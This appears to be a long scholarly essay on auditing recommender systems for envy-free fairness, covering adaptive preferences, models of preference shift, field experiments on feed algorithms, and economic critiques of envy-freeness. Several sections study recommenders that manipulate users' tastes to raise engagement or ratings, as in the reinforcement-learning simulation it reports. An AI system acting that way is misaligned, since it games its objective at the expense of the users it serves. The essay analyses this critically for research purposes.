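Philosophers have argued about this kind of change for decades under the name *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so nothing is wrong with his situation if only satisfied wants count. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the standard of justice when circumstances can shape people's wants to fit what they can get.

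Amartya Sen raised the same problem about poverty and oppression in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). He argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to desire little and take pleasure in small mercies, so measures of satisfied desire understate how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described a woman in Kerala who carried bricks for less pay than the men at the same kiln and didn't protest because she thought that was just how things were. Nussbaum proposed a list of capabilities, such as good health and education, that a society should secure for people whether or not they have learned to want them.

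The envy test deals with part of this objection, because it doesn't depend on whether people complain. A woman who is resigned to low pay still envies the men if she would rather have their wages. The test doesn't work when she no longer wants higher wages, which is closer to the fox's position and to Tess's.

Elster also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. If someone's preference changes because their options have changed, it should change back when the old options return, whereas what they have learned by experience should last. An auditor could test this by giving Tess regular access to jazz again. If her old preference quickly returned, that would suggest she had only adapted to the absence of jazz.

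There is still a good case for accepting people's present preferences. Every taste has some cause, so a taste isn't suspect merely because a recommender contributed to it. An auditor who overrules Tess has to decide which of her tastes are authentic, and may be tempted to reject the ones he or she dislikes. Present Tess is also the person who has to listen to the music. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists this last argument but doesn't treat it as decisive.

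These arguments are much stronger for deciding what to play Tess tomorrow than for judging whether the service treated her fairly last year. Her being content now doesn't make up for the months when she wanted jazz and Hugo got it.

### How fast could tastes move?

Dean and Morgenstern work out the mathematics of a simple case in Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They represent a user's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the user's preferences become

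p + η · (p · q) · q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable the user is. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If a recommender keeps showing a single item, and the user's liking for it is c₀ at first and cₜ after t recommendations, then

1/cₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/c₀² − 1).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so anyone who starts out liking the item even slightly ends up with a liking close to 1.

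With η = 0.1, this happens fast. Suppose Tess starts with her original values, 0.8 for jazz and 0.4 for pop, and her preferences lie between the two genres. Nine pop songs in a row would lower her value for jazz to about 0.51 and raise her value for pop to about 0.72, almost exactly the change in the invented example. After 20 songs, she would value pop at 0.95, and eventually she would dislike jazz.

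Dean and Morgenstern point out that getting high ratings then becomes almost trivial. The service only has to find something each user mildly likes and keep recommending it. Envy measured by users' present preferences would also disappear, because all users would value their own recommendations at nearly the highest possible level. The service could do this without learning what anyone liked best.

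Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim instead to recommend things people enjoy while leaving their preferences roughly where they started. Their method mixes items that shift a user's preferences in different directions so that the shifts cancel out, which requires a sufficiently varied catalogue. They also give conditions under which a recommender can work out someone's initial preferences from their reactions, even though each recommendation slightly changes what they prefer. Those estimates could supply the missing data for the second test, but only if preferences change as the model assumes.

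Keeping tastes fixed can cause envy. If the service had only jazz and pop, it could balance the pulls on Tess's tastes by playing jazz about 43% of the time and pop about 57%. Pop needs the larger share because she likes it less, so each pop song pulls her less. This mixture is worth about 0.57 by her original tastes, and she would envy Hugo by 0.23. A catalogue with more music close to her own taste would reduce this envy.

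The model also leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge works in the opposite direction. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites research showing that people like music more as it becomes familiar, up to a point, and then like it less. A service that played Tess nothing but pop might make her tired of pop and increase her envy.

### Judging recommendations by other preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way that a service could try to predict such changes before it introduces a new recommender. They train a model on records of what a recommender offered people and what they chose, and use it to simulate how people's preferences would develop under a different recommender. They then score the new recommendations against people's initial preferences, the preferences people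 would end up with, and the "natural" preferences people would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

The experiment used simulated users with known preferences. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its objective weighted all three scores equally.

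| Score by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current preferences** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| **Initial preferences** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| **Natural preferences** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best by the preferences it produced and worst by the other two standards. It had shifted users towards tastes that made them easier to predict and engage. Including the other two scores in the objective largely prevented this shift, but lowered the score by current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28.

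Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, these numbers don't measure how often it happens, but they do show how misleading present preferences can be when it does. An auditor would also have to rely on predicted preferences, which overrated the worst recommender. The learned model estimated that recommender's score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked it below the recommender with the broader objective.

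Natural preferences are a sensible compromise between the first two tests, because they let people change without giving the recommender credit for the changes it caused. But random recommendations also influence people. If 90% of the catalogue is pop, a random recommender will play Tess mostly pop. This standard also rules out the help a good teacher gives in developing someone's tastes further than they would have developed alone.

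Carroll et al. (2024) compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or forbids too much. Two of their examples are relevant to the tests for envy.

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100 because he has changed by then. If a system values each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, it should convert him whenever it expects to make at least three recommendations. The test of whole histories has the same fault if it uses the formula for V, because it would find that an unconverted Bob envies people whose recommender had converted them.

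In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Judged by his initial preferences, he envies anyone whose assistant pushes them into poetry. The second test can therefore favour a harmful change as well as count against a good one.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome. An auditor therefore can't tell manipulation from education just by looking at how people's preferences changed. They also need to know how the system brought about the change, such as whether it misled the user or hid the alternatives.

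The most cautious of the eight proposals allows a system to influence people only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of preferences they could come to have. In several of the examples, only doing nothing passes. A similarly cautious rule for envy would fail a recommender if a user envied anyone under *any* of the user's possible preferences, and hardly any recommender would pass. Failing a recommender only when the user envied someone under *all* of those preferences would be too lenient, because the service that gave Tess pop would pass. It seems better for an auditor to report envy under present and earlier preferences separately, and to treat a large difference as a reason to investigate.

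### How much do real recommenders change people?

The best recent experiments are about political attitudes, and most of the changes they found were small. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed.

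Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted attitudes on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The roughly 3,800 people who had been using the algorithm showed no comparable change when they switched it off. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

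This asymmetry is a problem for an audit that swaps recommendations, because removing a feed may not undo its effects. By Elster's test, the lasting change would look like learning. But Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. The content they were shown had therefore not returned to what it was before, so the result doesn't show whether the change would have lasted if it had.

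In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to change attitudes by using a browser extension to alter people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned each of the 9,386 users they analysed to one of five new ranking methods or to the normal feeds. Some methods promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news.

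Together, the new methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed whatever people saw on their phones.

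Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a much shorter exposure in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. More partisan recommendations changed what people watched but didn't detectably polarize their attitudes.

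Changes of this size would rarely alter the result of an envy audit. Suppose, roughly, that people's values for music on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is then less than 0.04. If one value rose by that much and another fell by the same amount, the gap between them would change by about 0.07, compared with 0.6 for Tess. A change of 0.07 matters only for people who were nearly indifferent.

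These results are somewhat reassuring for an audit that lasts a few weeks, but less so for one that asks how a service has changed its users over several years. The averages could also hide a few people who changed a great deal. Tastes in music may be easier to change than political opinions, which people have often held for a long time and hear about from many other sources. An auditor would need to know how much people valued recommendations before and after months of seeing them, which none of these experiments measured.

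### The audit changes people too

Showing Tess jazz to find out whether she would like it may cause her to like it. It may also cause the recommender to play her more jazz, which would change the policy being audited.

A campaign to get people to go to bed shows how far the effects of a small intervention can spread. In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. The platform boosted these videos only between 1 and 5 a.m., and each user received at most one boosted video. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 randomly chosen users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the sampled treatment users received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the sampled control users.

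The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the treatment group was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Recommendations also shifted toward videos about games and anime and away from those about books and cars.

Luo and colleagues think people's reactions revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and that it then adjusted their feeds. The lasting change in its recommendations supports this. But after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the recommender mainly detected an interest in celebrities. Users also watched a larger fraction of what they were offered in almost every category. This could be because the recommender chose better videos within each category or because users' preferences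 changed.

An envy audit would intervene far more heavily, since it can show each user thousands of borrowed recommendations. The auditor can prevent the recommender from learning from the audit by freezing everyone's policies or keeping the audit's data out of training. But the recommendations could still affect the user, which could bias the result either way. Borrowed music is mostly unfamiliar, so Tess may underrate it at first, come to like it more with repetition, and eventually get bored with it.

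An audit could detect some of the recommender's effect on preferences by comparing users' early reactions to other people's recommendations with their later ones. It could also use a control group of similar users who kept their own recommendations and occasionally rated other people's. Spreading other people's recommendations over many similar users would reduce the effect on any one person, but the audit would then measure first impressions and miss tastes that take months to acquire.

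### Could anyone audit for shaped preferences?

Nobody seems to have built an envy audit that accounts for preference shaping, even in simulation. The method from Do and colleagues compares different users' recommendations but assumes fixed tastes. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method tracks changing tastes but evaluates each user's recommendations separately, without testing whether another user's would have been better.

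An experiment on new users could combine the two. The service would ask new users to rate a broad sample of items, then use the ratings to group them by taste. It would randomly assign members of Tess's group to receive either the recommendations that people like Tess normally get or the ones that people like Hugo get. After six months, everyone would rate the original sample again, along with both kinds of recommendations.

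The first ratings would show envy before exposure, and the last would show envy judged by people's present preferences. Comparing the two halves of the group would show how each policy had changed people's tastes and how much they had enjoyed the six months. The results would still describe people like Tess as a group rather than Tess herself, and some newcomers would get poorly suited recommendations for half a year.

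The experiment also wouldn't show whose judgment should count. After six months, the listeners given jazz might all say they were glad of it, and those given pop might say the same about pop. Each half would then prefer its own history, so an auditor who used present preferences would find no envy, even if every listener had asked for jazz on the first day.

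## Can recommendations be free of envy and still unfair?

A recommender can be free of envy because it serves everyone well, or because nobody gets anything that the users it serves badly want. Aird and colleagues argue that this makes envy-freeness, and its relaxation EF1, generally unsuitable for measuring fairness in personalized recommendation. They find the criterion more convincing where people compete for something scarce, such as exposure in rankings.

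### Ninety-nine blue users and one red

In their example, 99 users like only blue items, and one user, from a protected group, likes only red items. Everyone sees five items, each worth 1 to a user who likes it and 0 to a user who doesn't. The first three systems in the table come from their paper, and the last two are additions.

| What the site shows | Utility of each blue user | Utility of the red user | Total utility | Users who envy someone |
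|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five blue items to everyone** | 5 | 0 | 495 | 0 |
| **Four blue items and one red to everyone** | 4 | 1 | 397 | 0 |
| **Two items they like and three they don't, to each user** | 2 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| **Three items they like and two they don't, to each user** | 3 | 3 | 300 | 0 |
| **Five items they like, to each user** | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

Recommending five blue items to everyone gives the highest total of the three original systems, but the red user gets nothing. That user doesn't envy anyone, because everybody else's list is as useless to them as their own. So the absence of envy isn't enough for fairness, and Do and colleagues go too far when they write that a system counts as fair if every user prefers their own recommendations.

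The example is less damaging to envy-freeness as a test of *personalized* systems. The first two systems show everyone the same list, so they can't cause envy whatever the list contains. If the site had a second red user and showed that person even one red item, the first red user would envy them. A large site may well have such a user, but it might not. The readers of niche books in Fedorova and colleagues' study had nobody to envy either.

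Some other measures do no better. Aird and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equally well served and close to 1 when one person gets everything. It is 0.01 for the five blue items and 0.0075 for the second system. Both values look like almost perfect equality because one user in a hundred barely affects the coefficient.

The difference in accuracy between the groups is much more informative. With five blue items, all the recommendations suit the blue users and none suit the red user, the largest gap possible. But this measure works only if the auditor already knows that the red user belongs to a separate group.

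### When everyone wants to swap

The third system is meant to show the opposite failure. Aird and colleagues call it perfectly fair because every user gets a utility of 2. But a blue user gets two blue items and three red ones, while a red user gets three blue and two red, so each envies users of the other colour.

This is a weak argument against envy-freeness, since everyone would gain from swapping. Thomson cites a 1974 theorem that if people can exchange bundles freely, at least one person envies nobody in any efficient allocation. If everyone envied someone, we could start with any person, move to someone they envy, and repeat until we returned to someone we had already visited. Everyone in that circle would gain by taking the next person's bundle. A system in which all 100 users envy someone therefore can't be efficient.

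Recommendations are non-rival, so the site can give the red user's list to all 99 blue users at once. Everyone's utility then rises from 2 to 3, and showing people only what they like raises it to 5. The third system is perfectly fair only by measures that leave out how users value one another's recommendations, and it would score just as well on those measures if everyone got 0. The envy test correctly detects this levelling down.

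(A relaxed test could miss it. With tolerances of 10%, the version that Do and colleagues propose for large systems would accept the third system, because each blue user envies only one person and the red user is only 1% of the population.)

### A site with its own aims

The red user might be badly served by accident, but a site can also have a reason to serve everyone badly. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which the most profitable envy-free policy gives every user a utility of zero. Suppose a site has 50 younger users and 50 older ones, and must show each of them one of three ads:

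| | Job ad | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment for showing it to a younger user** | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| **Payment for showing it to an older user** | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| **Value to any user** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The site earns the most, 100, by showing course A to the younger users and course B to the older ones. Both courses are worthless to everybody, so nobody envies anybody. Any criterion weaker than envy-freeness, including Kim and colleagues' own preference-informed fairness, also permits this policy.

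Individual fairness prevents it here, but only because of the payments. If all 100 people are alike for the task, the site must treat them identically. It earns 51 by showing everyone the job ad and 50 by showing everyone either course, so everyone sees the job ad and gets a utility of 1. If the job ad paid 0.49 per person, the site would show everyone the same worthless course. So a criterion that only compares people with one another can't guarantee that any of them is well served.

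Kim and colleagues accept this. They want to separate whether a system discriminates from whether it benefits people overall.

### The older debate in economics

In the extreme case, mentioned at the start, everyone gets nothing. Aird and colleagues credit this case to Thomson's survey. Economists can exclude it by requiring that people receive everything there is to divide, as Thomson's basic model does. A recommender has no fixed stock of songs to use up, so this requirement doesn't apply.

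Even for scarce goods, envy-freeness can conflict with other requirements. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues note that indivisible goods always have trivial envy-free allocations, but there may be none that is also complete or efficient. Deciding whether one exists is computationally hard.

Holcombe's *Absence of envy does not imply fairness* (1997) raises the different objection that an unfair procedure can produce an envy-free result. In his example, Tuesday divides bananas and coconuts into two bundles, and Caruso chooses one. Suppose there are 12 of each. Caruso values a coconut at 2 and a banana at 1, while Tuesday values them the other way round.

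Tuesday knows this, so she offers Caruso nine coconuts and keeps the other three and all the bananas. Both bundles are worth 18 to Caruso, so he is content with the coconuts. She could add a sliver of coconut to make sure. Tuesday's bundle is worth 27 to her. If Caruso had divided the goods, he would have got 27 and she would have got 18.

With these numbers, the result is free of envy, efficient and at least as good for both people as an equal split, but it still favours whoever does the dividing. A platform is in a similar position to Tuesday, because it predicts what people want and designs their options. Envy-freeness limits how differently the platform can treat its users, but not how much of the benefit it keeps.

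In *On the Fairness Literature*, Berliant, Dunz and Thomson replied that economists had already dealt with such concerns many times and that Holcombe shouldn't have focused only on envy. Holcombe answered that they hadn't disputed his claim, which was only that the absence of envy doesn't imply fairness. He seems to be right about that, though their reply is a good reason to combine envy-freeness with other criteria rather than discard it.

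Kolm (1996), in *Playing Fair with Fairness*, defends the principle as a basic case of equal liberty. On this view, the red user is as free as everyone else to choose among the site's lists. That equality doesn't help them, because every list is blue.

### What could be added?

The table shows how some additional requirements would apply to the system that gives everyone five blue items.

| Added requirement | Does it reject the system? | Extra data needed | Compares utility between people? |
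|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum total utility** | Only if the minimum is above 495 | None beyond users' utility for their own recommendations | Yes |
| **Minimum for each user, set by a baseline policy** | Yes, if the baseline includes red items | Each user's utility from the baseline | No |
| **Efficiency for users** | Yes, if the site can personalize | Users' utility from all feasible recommendations | No |
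| **Minimum share of each user's best possible utility** | Yes | Each user's best feasible recommendations | Only by treating equal shares as equally good |
| **Equal average utility for each group** | Yes | Group membership | Yes |

Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the optimization to meet a minimum, either for total utility or for each person's utility. A minimum for each person protects the red user, but a minimum total doesn't, because the total of 495 is already 99% of the highest any system could achieve. If each person's minimum is based on their own preferences, setting it requires no comparison between people.

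In the example with the three ads, the site has to show the job ad half the time to give every user at least 0.5, which lowers its income from 100 to 75.5.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kim and colleagues propose an individually fair policy, but if the job ad pays only 0.49, the site's most profitable individually fair policy also gives everyone zero, so the baseline protects nobody. Someone other than the decision-maker needs to set the baseline, as with the fallback classifier in Zafar and colleagues' preferred impact.

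Economists have a standard baseline for scarce goods, which Thomson calls the *equal-division lower bound*. It requires everyone to like their bundle at least as much as an equal share of every good. An envy-free and efficient allocation can fail to meet this bound, and with three or more people, an allocation that meets it can still cause envy.

For a recommender, the nearest equivalent is probably a random selection from the catalogue, which Saito and Joachims use as a minimum for items. An auditor could measure its value fairly easily by occasionally showing users random items. If half of the catalogue is red, a random list of five is worth 2.5 on average to the red user, so the all-blue system falls below the minimum. But if only 1% of the catalogue is red, the list is worth 0.05, and the minimum offers almost no protection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria take the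 set of outcomes as given, which is a problem when those outcomes already favour the majority.

**Efficiency.** If the site can personalize, the all-blue system is inefficient, because the site could show the red user red items without making anyone else worse off. More generally, when outcomes are non-rival and the site can choose each user's recommendations separately, efficiency for users means giving everyone the best recommendations available. That also removes all envy, which makes the envy test redundant.

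This requirement is very strong because it leaves the site no room to pursue its own aims. But it becomes far too weak if the site's income counts as one of the interests at stake. Showing everyone a worthless course is then efficient, because any other policy would cost the site money. If the site has to show everyone the same list, a list of five blue items is also efficient, because adding a red item would hurt the blue users.

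**The best feasible recommendation.** A less demanding option is to require that every user gets a reasonable share of the best the site could do for them. Greenwood and colleagues measure this share as

Uᵢ = Σ ρᵢⱼ · wᵢⱼ / maxⱼ wᵢⱼ, summed over all items j,

where ρᵢⱼ is the probability of recommending item j to user i, and wᵢⱼ is the item's utility to that user. With five blue items, the share is 1 for each blue user and 0 for the red user. Greenwood and colleagues maximize the lowest share, which helps whoever is furthest from their own best.

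Dividing by the maximum removes differences in scale between users, but the share still depends on where each user's zero is. Adding 5 to the red user's value for every list would raise their share from 0/5 to 5/10 without changing their preferences. The envy test doesn't have this problem, because adding the same number to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is larger.

Finding the best feasible recommendation also takes much more data. Showing a user each of 10,000 items once would take 200 days at 50 items a day. The site could use its own predictions instead, but if it wrongly predicts that the red user likes blue items, their predicted share will be 1. Do and colleagues argue that auditing for envy can be feasible where auditing for the best possible recommendations isn't, because there are far fewer users than policies that might be best for someone.

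The two audits would give nearly the same result if every policy that could be best for someone were close to some user's policy. That isn't so in the colour example, because nobody has anything like an all-red list.

The auditor could therefore improve the audit by inventing a few policies for tastes that the site may neglect, such as one that shows only red items, and testing them alongside the policies borrowed from real users. The algorithm that Do and colleagues use to audit one user would work without changes, because it only compares the rewards from different policies. The audit would take longer with each added policy, and the auditor would have to guess which tastes to include.

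Do and colleagues propose envy-freeness as a "complementary diagnosis" alongside parity and equal utility. When a test finds envy, it also identifies a remedy: the recommendations that somebody else already gets. An equal-utility test can detect that the red user is poorly served, but it doesn't show what would improve the service.

Rampisela and colleagues found that the choice of measure can reverse how fair a recommender looks. On short videos, one of their seven recommenders gave 4% of users a successful recommendation, while another gave 12% of users one. When the researchers averaged each user's envy toward the person they envied most, the first recommender had the lowest average of the seven. But it had the highest share of users with envy above 0.05. The standard deviation of users' scores, a common measure of unequal utility, tended to make the more effective recommenders look less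 fair.

Their own measure compares how well the system serves each pair of users and gives more weight to pairs with similar histories. This makes sense when some users are harder to please, but it would not detect the difference in service between the red user and the blue users. The blue users are all served equally well, so pairs of them show no difference, and if the red user's history has nothing in common with theirs, pairs that include the red user get a weight of zero.
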